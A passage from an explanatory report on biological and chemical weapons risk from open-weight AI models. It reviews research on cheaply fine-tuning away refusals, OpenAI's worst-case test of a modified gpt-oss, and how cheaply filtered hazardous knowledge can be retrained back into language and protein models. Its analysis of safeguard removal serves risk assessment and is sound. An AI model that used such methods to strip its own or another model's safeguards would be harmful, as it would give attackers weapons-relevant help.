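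The safeguards on a closed model therefore block most people most of the time, but they stop novices more reliably than skilled jailbreakers, so how much they protect depends on who the attackers are. Even a skilled jailbreaker has to get past the current safeguards each time, on a service that may be recording the attempt, while someone who modifies an open model has to remove its safeguards only once.

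### The hardware needed

The largest open models do not run on ordinary computers. GLM-5.2 has 750 billion weights, according to Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. CAISI ran it in a compressed form that takes about one byte per weight, so the weights alone need about 750 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H200, one of the types of processor CAISI used, holds 141 gigabytes, so just loading the model takes at least six of them. Each typically sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

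Kimi K3 is bigger still, with 2.8 trillion weights, and K3.1 Pro uses the same base (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Storing the weights would take 20 H200s at one byte per weight, or ten at half a byte. K3 uses only part of its network for each word it produces, which reduces computation, but the machine still has to store the rest. The smaller gpt-oss model, with about 20 billion weights, takes up a little over ten gigabytes at half a byte per weight and fits on a good laptop. It is also much less capable, so the open models that anyone can run at home are not the ones that trail the frontier by six months.

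Cost is a weaker barrier for people who rent, and almost anyone can afford to use a large open model that way. In the comparison by Constantinides and Quick, a full answer from an open model cost between 4 cents and 99 cents, and the whole experiment cost $4.59. AISI estimates that a long simulated hacking attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with $85 for the closed models in its comparison.

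Using one of the largest open-weight models in private costs more than using it through a hosting company. A hosting company's customer normally gets the model with its refusals in place and leaves a record of the requests. A person who wants a private, modified copy has to buy processors or rent them by the hour, and set up the software. Renting leaves a payment record, but the company that owns the machines would not normally read what the model writes. A small organisation or a technically able individual with some money could manage this. A novice would probably be deterred, and might use a smaller model or a hosted one instead.

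## What fine-tuning changes: willingness and ability

Fine-tuning can make an open-weight model willing to answer questions it used to refuse, and it can make the model better at answering them. Both effects appear in Premise 4, but the evidence is much stronger for the first. Removing a model's refusals takes few resources and doesn't have to reduce its general ability. Making the model better at weapons-relevant biology takes specialist data, skilled staff and a lot of computing power. OpenAI made the most thorough published attempt in 2025, and its model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

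### Two separate effects

A user gets useful help only if the model answers and the answer is right. If r is the share of questions the model refuses and a is its accuracy on the rest, then:

share of questions answered correctly = (1 − r) × a

Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous questions and is right on 40% of those it answers, so that it gives a correct answer to 4% of them. Removing its refusals raises this to 40%. Training that improved its accuracy from 40% to 50% but left the refusals in place would raise it only to 5%. (The formula assumes that the model would be equally accurate on the questions it refuses, which nobody can check while it refuses them.)

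How much refusals lower a model's score depends on the test. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows that Beam, an open-weight model, refused 4.9% of a set of advanced biology research problems and scored 37.9% overall, or 39.8% with refusals excluded. By contrast, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored about 0% on a set of long questions about creating biological threats because it refused them all. After fine-tuning, it beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%.

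As jefftk (2023) pointed out in *Public Weights?*, refusals are easy to remove because refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in its weights, and more training can reverse it. Most users do not need to do this themselves. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Once one competent person publishes a modified copy, a novice can download it as easily as the original.

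Ability is harder to add than willingness. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining. Someone who wants to teach a model specialist skills afterwards needs good examples of those skills and must know how to improve one skill without damaging others. OpenAI found that assembling some of its training material took more expertise than a novice would probably have.

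An open model connected to a web browser can also look up facts that are not in its weights, without any further training. This complicates the distinction between willingness and ability, because a test may show a large gain in ability that comes mostly from the browser.

### The modified Llama 2

An early experiment shows both effects. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (2023), Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues recruited 17 people from the Boston area, ranging from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. The participants had one to three hours to find out how someone could obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. They questioned two versions of Llama 2, then the largest model with public weights. The "Base" version was Meta's own, with its refusals in place. Outside developers had fine-tuned the "Spicy"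 version to answer anything.

The researchers told participants to make their pretended malicious intentions obvious, because they expected future models to have much better safeguards and wanted Base's refusals of openly malicious questions to stand in for those. Eleven of the 17 participants followed this instruction closely. Base almost always refused to help these 11, while Spicy nearly always tried to. All but one of the participants reported that Spicy was much more helpful.

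No participant obtained all the necessary information, although one came very close. The researchers then questioned Spicy themselves and found that it could supply each missing piece if asked correctly. Base had the same abilities, but getting past its refusals took laborious work. The fine-tuning had therefore reduced the model's refusals without adding to its knowledge.

Creating the Spicy version cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5 million of computing to train the original. Gopal and colleagues then spent about $20 training Spicy further on published virology papers, but its accuracy and abilities did not noticeably improve. This is only weak evidence that ability is hard to add, because they spent so little and reported no test scores for the attempt.

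The main objection to the experiment is that it had no control group that used only the internet. Each participant used both versions of the model and could also search the web, so nobody can tell how far they would have got with a search engine alone. *Propaganda or Science*, an essay from the same period, made a similar complaint about the wider debate. It examined every citation about biological risk in a policy paper that argued for banning powerful open models. It concluded that, apart from statements by Anthropic that relied on unpublished data, the evidence ultimately came from a single experiment without a control group.

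jefftk, who worked with some of the researchers at SecureBio, thought the paper confused two claims. One is that publishing weights lets others remove the safeguards easily, which the experiment demonstrated well. The other is that models of the time, once stripped of safeguards, already helped people get the key information for causing a pandemic. To test that, the researchers needed a group without a model. jefftk guessed that such a group would do quite a bit worse, but a prediction market put the chance of this at only 17%.

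Gopal and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They claimed only that a model makes the information quicker to find and easier to understand, not that it was unavailable elsewhere. This is reasonable, but it restates premise 1, which their experiment could not test. The controlled trials that RAND and OpenAI published a few months later found that the chatbots of the time gave at most a small advantage.

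Telling participants to be openly malicious also made the difference between the two versions look bigger. A real attacker would disguise their purpose, and Base would presumably have given more answers to such questions. The result is therefore most relevant to comparisons with closed models that have very good safeguards, which many closed models still lack.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Developers had usually reported how often a model refused unsafe requests as released, which reveals little about what it could do after someone modified it. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI went further by testing modified versions of the larger of the two gpt-oss models. It trained one version to stop refusing, and another both to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology. It did not release either version.

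OpenAI imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least $1 million. It assumed this attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million processor-hours. That would cost $4 million to $6 million at $2 to $3 an hour, which is about what Gopal and colleagues' figures imply for renting an older processor. The imagined attacker could therefore afford a good part of that run, and was far better equipped than the lone novice in most discussions of bioterrorism.

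Fine-tuning the model to remove refusals cut its refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general tests such as GPQA.

The results for ability were more mixed. OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with human experts and with a non-refusing version of o3, its closed model from April 2025.

| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions about biological threats | Lower | Higher |
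| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | One point higher | Above the 80th-percentile expert (63%), below the experts' most common answers (80%) |
| Finding errors in published protocols | Lower | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Lower | Below the 80th-percentile expert (36.4%) |

The one-point lead over o3 means little. OpenAI ran these tests on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, and when it tested the released version for the model card, o3 scored highest on the tacit-knowledge test too.

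The protocol results are more informative, because OpenAI had noticed early on that the model was furthest behind experts in this area and had given it extra training there, but it still did not catch up. This weakness also matters more than a low score on a test of facts would, because finding out why an experiment failed is the kind of help a novice in a laboratory needs most.

SecureBio ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3, and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 when both could browse the web. On OpenAI's own tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open model, though usually by a small margin. Another open model often matched or nearly matched the original gpt-oss.

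OpenAI attributes most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding browsing. Its parallel attempt to make the model better at hacking supports this explanation. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time, so neither change could raise the scores much. Training on hacking problems then improved the scores so little that chance could explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because hacking and biology need different skills, but it suggests that even a well-funded attacker gains much less from specialist training than from removing refusals.

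### From "below o3" to "acceptable to release"

OpenAI used these results to justify the release in two ways. It had judged o3 to be below "High", its threshold for meaningfully helping novices create biological threats, so a model no better than o3 should be below that threshold too. It also argued that gpt-oss added little to what people could do with existing open models.

The comparison with o3 is reassuring only if o3 was comfortably below the threshold, and it may not have been. METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release, described o3 as close to the threshold. o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests METR considered, all but the one on published protocols. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for the "High" rating. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell how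 close o3 was to them. OpenAI had also treated ChatGPT Agent as "High" less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss. The company therefore saw only a small gap between a model it could publish and one that needed its strictest biological safeguards.

In trials with people, models of o3's generation helped novices a great deal with written biology questions but did not clearly help them with laboratory work, so the trials do not settle how dangerous a model like o3 is. OpenAI's judgement that o3 was below "High" was reasonable on this evidence, as long as "High" means helping people make something and not just understand it.

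The tests might also have missed some of what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI acknowledges that most of them are harmless stand-ins for key steps, and that their scores do not measure what a person could do with the model. OpenAI used fairly simple tools and limited training data, and it did not try restoring the biology material it had left out of pretraining. METR, an outside reviewer, could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, a deadline an attacker would not face. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations.

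A worst-case test covers only the attack methods available when it is run. Those methods can improve after a release, when the developer can no longer respond. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes such a change for biological models, which learn mainly from protein or genome data. Fine-tuning one used to take time and experience in computational biology, but AI coding assistants now do more of the work. If the same is true of language models, what OpenAI imagined a skilled attacker doing in 2025 could be possible for a much less skilled one a few years later.

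The comparison with other open models has a different flaw, and correcting it would strengthen OpenAI's conclusion. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, and in its own tests it gave gpt-oss a browser but not the other open models. Suppose a rival scores 50% as released and would score 55% after similar treatment, while the fine-tuned gpt-oss scores 54%. The published comparison would show gpt-oss four points ahead, but an attacker who could fine-tune either model would do slightly better with the rival. OpenAI probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added because it underestimated how capable the existing open models already were. This makes the release look less risky, although the overall risk from open models looks higher.

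The result also depended on timing, since gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance if it had been released a few weeks earlier. When OpenAI began the comparison, the main open rival to gpt-oss was DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out during the work, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Even against these newer models, gpt-oss had a statistically significant lead on the unpublished protocols, with or without fine-tuning, so the conclusion that it "adds little" did not hold for every skill.

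The test is fairly good evidence that releasing gpt-oss added little to the biological risk from open models in August 2025, but weaker evidence that a modified gpt-oss could not seriously help anyone cause biological harm. When OpenAI presented the study at a 2026 conference, the abstract framed the conclusion in terms of marginal risk, describing the "net new harm" from the release as limited.

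Developers can no longer justify a new leading open model by comparing it with o3, because by CAISI's measure the open-weight GLM-5.2 matches a closed model eight months newer than o3. Reflection AI tested gpt-oss, Beam and 11 other open models on practical questions about dangerous pathogens, without anyone first training them for harm. The models scored between 48.3% and 61%, compared with an expert reference score of 31%.

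Reflection AI instead relied on the marginal comparison, judging that Beam adds no material biological risk because similar open models already exist. The company's biology and chemistry results don't include a version of Beam fine-tuned for harm. It also ran a small trial in which ten people without scientific training used Beam and ten used Kimi K3 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, and Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help.

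That conclusion is too strong. The company does not report removing the refusals from either model, so participants may have scored zero because a model refused, because it lacked the necessary information, or because they could not use its answers. Downloading a modified copy would solve only the first problem for an attacker. The trial also had no internet-only group, the same gap that critics found in Gopal and colleagues' experiment three years earlier.

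### Side effects of ordinary fine-tuning

Most people who fine-tune open models have no interest in weapons, but their work can still weaken a model's refusals. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that two small open models, from Google and Meta, became substantially less safe after fine-tuning on harmless school-level maths problems. The damage was greater when researchers deliberately trained models on harmful material.

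*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that models refuse harmful requests because a mechanism near their output routes those requests towards a refusal, and that ordinary fine-tuning disrupts this routing. If so, a model can stop refusing without any change in what it knows about biology. This would also explain why researchers can often restore the refusals afterwards.

Developers face a milder version of the problem in their own training. Reflection AI trained one version of Beam for safety and another for general ability, then combined them into a final model. The safety training had raised the rate at which the model properly handled harmful requests by about 8% in relative terms, and combining the two versions lowered it by about 4%. The final model also answered more harmless questions, so the change was partly an improvement. Still, Reflection AI lost some of the safety gain even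 though it was watching the refusal rate closely, and a hospital or small firm adapting the finished model may not check the rate at all.

Researchers are working on ways to prevent fine-tuning from weakening refusals. The method proposed in *RefusalGuard* preserved refusals much better than standard fine-tuning when the new training was harmless, and the models still learned the maths reasonably well. In a related test on a Qwen model, however, accuracy on the maths problems was 63.5% with the method and 72.5% without it. Such methods could prevent the accidental loss of refusals if people choose to use them. They offer little protection against someone who wants to remove the refusals, because that person can use standard fine-tuning instead.

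Fine-tuning that accidentally removes a model's refusals probably adds little to the risk from determined attackers, who can already download models that do not refuse. It matters more for services built on open models, where a company may believe that the original safety training still works. A user who casually attempts misuse, or whose innocent question leads to dangerous information, may then get an answer that the original model would not have given.

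An accidental gain in ability could be more serious. OpenAI recognised that training a model for general scientific skills might also make it more useful for causing harm. A biotechnology company has much of what an attacker lacks, including expert staff, good data, a computing budget and a legitimate reason to use them. If such a company trained an open model to plan and troubleshoot virology experiments and then published the model, it would have done the difficult part of an attacker's work. Anyone could then easily remove the model's refusals, if the company's training had not already weakened them.

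OpenAI's test did not cover this possibility. METR notes that it was not asked to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. It gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains a model and then releases the weights for others to build on.

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much ordinary scientific fine-tuning improves a language model's weapons-relevant abilities. OpenAI's results suggest the gains may be modest, since its own specialists could not bring gpt-oss up to expert level at finding errors in protocols. But they had limited data and a release schedule to meet. A company whose business depends on finding such errors might spend years training a model to do it, using private records of its own failed experiments, and might start from a much better open model than gpt-oss. The original developer cannot measure these gains before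 release, because the improved model does not exist yet.

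## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals is easy because the hazardous knowledge stays in the weights. A developer can try to keep that knowledge out by leaving hazardous material out of the data the model first learns from, which researchers call pretraining data filtering. Anyone who wants the knowledge then has to teach it to the model. Filtering is the most durable safeguard researchers have so far built into open weights, and it seems to do little damage to a model's other abilities. But in the two main experiments, the computing needed to undo it cost less than $100, and a filtered language model can still use hazardous information that a user gives it.

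### Ignorance and silence

Suppose one employee has read a secret file and signed an agreement not to discuss it, while another has never seen the file. A bribe might make the first employee talk, but the second would have nothing to reveal without getting hold of the file and studying it.

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold hazardous knowledge it still has, so an attacker who removes the refusals can get that knowledge. If the model never saw the hazardous material, removing its refusals yields only poor answers, and the attacker also has to find good material and train the model on it.

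Tamper resistance is the effort needed to undo a safeguard by training the model further. Researchers usually measure it in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after the model processes a small batch of examples. They also measure it in tokens (the word fragments a model reads) or computing cost. These measures don't include the work of collecting the training material or the skill needed to use it.

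The early safeguards were weak by these measures. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method meant to make a safeguard survive hundreds of steps of fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers later found the method resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models noticeably less fluent. All such methods added the safeguard after the model had learned the dangerous material.

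### The Deep Ignorance experiment

O'Brien, Casper and their colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI or at AISI, tried filtering the training data instead. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on the full collection and the others on the same collection with most of its documents on dual-use biology removed.

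Simple software first searched each document for terms that often appear in dangerous material. About 8% of documents contained enough of these terms to raise suspicion, and the rest went straight into the training data. The strictest filter discarded all of the suspicious documents. For the last stage of training, a milder version used a small language model to check the suspicious documents and restore the harmless ones. These checks added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

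O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on biology questions that stand in for weapons knowledge without being dangerous themselves. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original multiple-choice test, where guessing should score 25%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They scored somewhat higher on the multiple-choice version, but still below the unfiltered model. The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects other than biology.

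Next the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the knowledge they lacked. The models resisted about 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, while earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps at most. The test stopped there, so it did not measure how much training would restore the knowledge. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) treats 10,000 steps as roughly the amount needed, and estimates that one such run costs about $50 in computing.

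Fine-tuning on general text also did not increase the filtered models' knowledge of the hazardous topics, but it quickly disabled a safeguard that the researchers had added after pretraining. This is an advantage of filtering for a hospital or small firm that adapts an open model, because ordinary fine-tuning cannot accidentally bring back knowledge that the model never had.

To strengthen the filter, the researchers had another model rewrite biology documents to include errors, then added the results to the training data. They hoped to give the filtered models false beliefs that an attacker would have to correct, but this gave no convincing extra protection and often raised the models' scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

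Filtering also does not make a model refuse. Without refusal training, a filtered model will still try to answer a dangerous question, but it will answer badly. O'Brien and colleagues point to other experiments in which removing toxic text from the training data did not reliably make models behave better. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything.

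The result may not apply to leading models. The models in the experiment were small and briefly trained, could not hold a conversation, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers stopped improving them once the unfiltered model got half the questions right on the original test.

### Handing the model the missing page

A filtered model may not have learned a fact in training, but it can still use that fact if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and tested models on them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract.

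A second safeguard, called circuit breaking, reduced this problem. It trains a finished model so that hazardous topics disrupt its internal processing, and models with it often failed even when the prompt contained the answer. But further training can remove it, and none of the defences in the experiment, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

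This is a serious limit because language models now routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person could find it too, so the model adds little. That is true of an easily recognised fact on a single page, but less true when someone has to choose among many papers and explain them to a beginner, which seems to be much of the help novices in the uplift trials got from models. Filtering works better for knowledge that is hard to find online, such as practical tips buried in old discussions, because the model is less likely to find it by searching.

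### Weaker results from Anthropic and OpenAI

In the same month as *Deep Ignorance*, Anthropic published its own experiment, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one of each pair on ordinary data and the other on data from which an automated classifier had removed harmful CBRN information. The filter was meant to cover all four kinds of weapon, which most work in this field does not, but the published results combine them in a single score.

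Filtering the training data lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about harmful topics from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the unfiltered model was only 8.7 points better than chance, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction, which also means that two-thirds of the measured knowledge remained. Performance on harmless tests did not fall significantly. Chen and colleagues did not test whether fine-tuning could restore the lost knowledge.

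Their experience also shows how hard it is to decide what to remove. They tried six ways of detecting harmful documents, and the most accurate one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but a language model had written the test documents. When the researchers used Claude as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

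OpenAI found that filtering had even less effect on gpt-oss. The company had screened the model's training data for hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, and cut several biology datasets by about half. It then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that did about as well on general tests and was trained without the same cut. After OpenAI trained both models to stop refusing, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as expected from its general ability.

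OpenAI concluded from this that reducing the data had not been an easy way to improve safety, but also that an attacker might not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The second conclusion is only somewhat reassuring, because the most likely reason the extra training would not help is that the model had already learned most of the material.

Arithmetic explains part of the difference in results. If a developer drops half of all biology documents at random, a fact that appears in five of them has only about a 3% chance (0.5⁵) of disappearing completely. A filter that catches 95% of relevant documents has a 77% chance of removing all five copies, but only a 36% chance of removing every copy if there are 20. Both methods probably have a larger effect than these figures suggest, because a model may need to see a fact more than once to learn it. Dropping half the documents at random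 is therefore a poor test of filtering. The comparison between gpt-oss and o4-mini is also weak evidence of whether screening for hazardous material worked, because nobody published a version of gpt-oss trained without that screening.

The filters also differed in strictness. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much, while Chen and colleagues chose a setting that did not significantly harm their model's knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology. Chen and colleagues' model also knew little about the harmful topics even without filtering, so any filter had less to take away.

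How well filtering appears to work also depends on the test. Even without memorized facts, a capable model may be able to work out why an experiment failed by reasoning from biology that no filter would remove. Anthropic, which has developed an experimental method called GRAM for controlling access to dual-use knowledge, warns that some of these abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no technique can separate them. If that is right, filtering will work best on weak models and factual tests, where it has looked best so far.

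Some evidence points the other way. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, and found that filtering can work despite mistakes about what to remove, provided that the training run is large enough. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the same work found that filtering reduced the capabilities of larger models more, at least up to 1.8 billion weights. But a model of that size is tiny by 2026 standards. No published experiment appears to compare a strictly filtered model as capable as gpt-oss with an otherwise identical unfiltered one.

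Developers' claims about their own filtering are hard to judge. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had explained precisely what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

### Biological models

Biological models trained on proteins treat a protein as a string of letters from a 20-letter alphabet, with one letter for each common amino acid. Those trained on genomes do the same with the four letters of DNA. These models can propose new sequences and predict whether a mutation will damage a protein, but they cannot explain a laboratory method to a beginner. According to GovAI, biosecurity specialists at first expected language models to "raise the floor" by helping novices, and biological models to "raise the ceiling" by letting experts do things nobody could do before.

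Biological AI models are much smaller than leading language models, which makes them easier to train, share and modify. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) says that developers typically release them with open weights. Epoch AI's wider survey, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models and finds open weights for only about 23%, although developers have published the code needed to run 58%. Both can be right if the many minor models in the survey are less open than the few that most people use. About one in five of the surveyed models is a fine-tuned version of an existing one, so a single open release can support a lot of later work.

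*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a summary of the 2026 edition of the international safety report, reports that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. Among the best-performing tools, 23% had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the best tools was both. The summary also mentions that researchers have used biological models to design a heavily modified virus, though it infects only bacteria.

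Refusal training makes little sense for a model that outputs amino acid sequences, because its input contains no request that could be recognised as malicious. Developers who want a safeguard inside the weights have therefore mostly filtered the training data, and according to AISI, some have cited this filtering to justify releasing a model openly.

### What Evo 2 could relearn

Evo 2, a genome model with up to 40 billion weights, is the best-known example. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, other animals and plants. They did not want an open model to help anyone manipulate or design viruses that cause human disease.

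In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested whether further training could undo the effect of the exclusion. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the kind of viral data its developers had excluded. They withheld some details of their method because of the risk of misuse.

The first test measured how well the model predicts the next letter of a genome. A model guessing at random among the four letters of DNA would score 4, and a perfect model would score 1. On viruses that the researchers had kept out of the retraining data, the original model scored 3.83, hardly better than guessing, and the retrained model scored 3.55. A comparison version, retrained only on viruses that infect bacteria, scored 3.73. The difference between the two retrained versions was too small to rule out chance.

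In the second test, the models had to identify mutations that help a virus escape the immune system, for a virus that none of them had seen. The score was how often a model ranked such a mutation above another one, so guessing would score 50%. The original Evo 2 did no better than guessing, the retrained version scored 59%, and an existing specialist tool scored 80%.

The retraining brought back a little ability, some of which extended to an unfamiliar virus. But an attacker would still have done better on this task with an existing tool. Black and colleagues note that one general model might be useful for many tasks they did not test, and that they examined only prediction, not the design of new sequences. They also had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have damaged the model.

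A separate project by Scale AI, Princeton University, SecureBio and others reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Scale AI reports that a biological model trained on filtered data may still hold harmful knowledge in its inner layers, and that common techniques can recover it. If so, filtering did not fully prevent the model from learning the subject, perhaps because it could infer some of it from data on related organisms.

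Neither project could measure how much ability the filter had removed, because there is no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with. Measuring this requires training two versions of the same model, one with the filter and one without.

### The filtered protein models

In 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, from AISI, the University of Oxford, SecureBio and elsewhere, trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights, using the design of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein models. They trained some on all the available proteins and others on data with viral proteins removed. The removals ranged from the proteins of human-infecting viruses alone to those of all viruses and their close relatives.

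In one test, filtering limited how much larger models improved on viral proteins but had almost no effect on their improvement on other proteins. The models ranked mutations by how much they would affect a protein, and were scored on how closely their rankings matched laboratory results, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for perfect agreement. Without filtering, the largest model scored 0.196 higher than the smallest on viral proteins. A filter that removed all viral proteins from the training data cut that gain to 0.071, about a third as much. On other proteins, the gain was 0.232 without the filter and 0.231 with it.

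Filtering had a larger effect on larger models, as Rathi and Radford had found for language. Removing more data helped, but each increase helped much less than the last. In the second-largest model, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many proteins as the narrowest, but did only 1.6 times as much damage to the model's predictions of viral proteins.

The filter's effect varied widely between virus families, which the average doesn't show. In the largest model, a single family accounted for most of the loss in predicting proteins. It was also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that the model had become worse at judging mutations. For some other families, the filter made almost no difference. A developer who reported only the average could give a false impression of safety for a virus that the filter had barely affected.

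Retraining on the missing proteins then restored nearly all of the lost ability. Renting the computing power cost between $47 and $79 in the most expensive case. The retrained models became very slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but this is unlikely to deter anyone. Even training on proteins the filter had allowed restored part of the ability to judge viral mutations, whereas ordinary fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* restored nothing.

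AISI summarises filtering as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". Even this verdict is provisional, because the researchers trained only one model of each kind, used one family of designs, and stopped training well short of the original ESM-2. Longer training would probably have made the filter's effect larger. They also measured how well the models handle viral proteins, which is quite different from how much the models would help someone cause harm.

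The cost of restoring the ability rose steeply with model size. By the researchers' own conversion rate, it was about $1 for a model with 150 million weights, $14 or $15 for one with 650 million, and $47 to $79 for one with 3 billion. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, it would reach $5,000 to $8,000 for a model with 300 billion weights. If it rose with the square of the size, which is closer to the increase between the first two models, it would reach roughly half a million dollars or more. Three data points from one kind of model are too few to show which projection is right, and the answer determines whether filtering could ever be a serious financial barrier. Nobody would pay more to repair a filtered model than to train an unfiltered one, so the cost of training, which keeps falling, sets an upper limit on that barrier.

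### Whom a cheap barrier stops

An obvious objection is that a safeguard offers little protection if it can be removed for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept much of this. They write that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, and that anyone able to run 100 steps could run several thousand more for little extra money. According to a contribution to *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion started by one of the study's lead researchers, aggressive filtering may work for a while but will not hold up as models become more capable.

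The reply is that, besides computing power, an attacker needs suitable training material and the skill to use it and to tell whether the training worked. O'Brien and colleagues think that, for language models, getting the material may become the main obstacle. The research datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make and contain only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Assembling the real material would take more expertise, and a person with that expertise would have less need of the model.

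This reply is fairly strong for language models but weak for biological ones. Language models might help novices most, and novices could not produce expert training material and might not notice if it was wrong. Most users of biological models are already specialists, and Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the relevant protein data is public. The filter in their experiment would mainly have stopped people who could not have done much with the model anyway.

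AI is also lowering the skill required. AISI and SecureBio have built a test of whether coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, can recreate biological tools from the partial information their developers have published. AISI expects agents to get better at this as they improve at research and programming (*Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?*, 2026). An agent that can rebuild a missing tool could presumably retrain an existing one, which is usually easier.

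How long a filter keeps working may matter more than how well it works at first. In the invented example from earlier, half of all attackers used an open model, which caused an average of 2,000 extra deaths per decade. If filtering meant that only one attacker in ten could get the same help from the model, the estimate would fall to 400. But if one skilled person restored the knowledge and published the result, other attackers could download that copy, and the estimate would return to 2,000. People have already published copies of open models with the refusals removed. The same may happen more slowly with filtered knowledge, because far fewer people can restore it and those who can have less reason to share it.

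Filtering also has a drawback for legitimate users. Black and colleagues point out that a model that knows little about viruses may be less useful for designing vaccines, particularly in an epidemic, when speed matters most. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could give trusted scientists a library of the missing material and keep it from everyone else. With open weights, a virologist who needs the knowledge has to restore it in much the same way as an attacker would, though probably with better data.

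## Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

The findings on biological weapons apply only partly to the other three kinds, because attackers face different obstacles. Chemical weapons are the most similar to biological ones, since making them takes considerable knowledge, but most chemical attackers have fallen short on quantity and delivery. For nuclear and radiological weapons, the main obstacle is getting the material, which a model cannot supply. Researchers have published some evidence on AI and chemical weapons, but very little on AI and the other two.

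### What past plots show

To judge whether the plans in their Amazon-led trial were realistic, Gupta and colleagues looked up how often real plots by non-state attackers had succeeded.

| Weapon | Plots to release an agent | Attackers used the agent | 100 or more casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 387 | 214 (55%) | 11 (3%) |
| Biological | 89 | 23 (26%) | 0 |
| Radiological | 42 | 3 (7%) | 0 |

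The counts exclude vague plans and people who only wanted to make threats. Chemical plotters used their agent more than half the time, but only about one use in 20 caused 100 casualties. Getting a toxic chemical therefore seems much easier than harming many people with it.

The zero for biology offers limited reassurance because it excludes a 1984 attack in which a cult in Oregon gave about 750 people food poisoning, and because no list of past attacks can show how many people a deliberate pandemic would kill.

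No non-state group has ever built a nuclear bomb, so Gupta and colleagues counted thefts of nuclear material instead. Authorities recovered the material in 19 of the 23 known thefts or unauthorised transfers of the most dangerous nuclear materials. The count excludes undiscovered thefts, so the true recovery rate may be lower.

### Aum Shinrikyo

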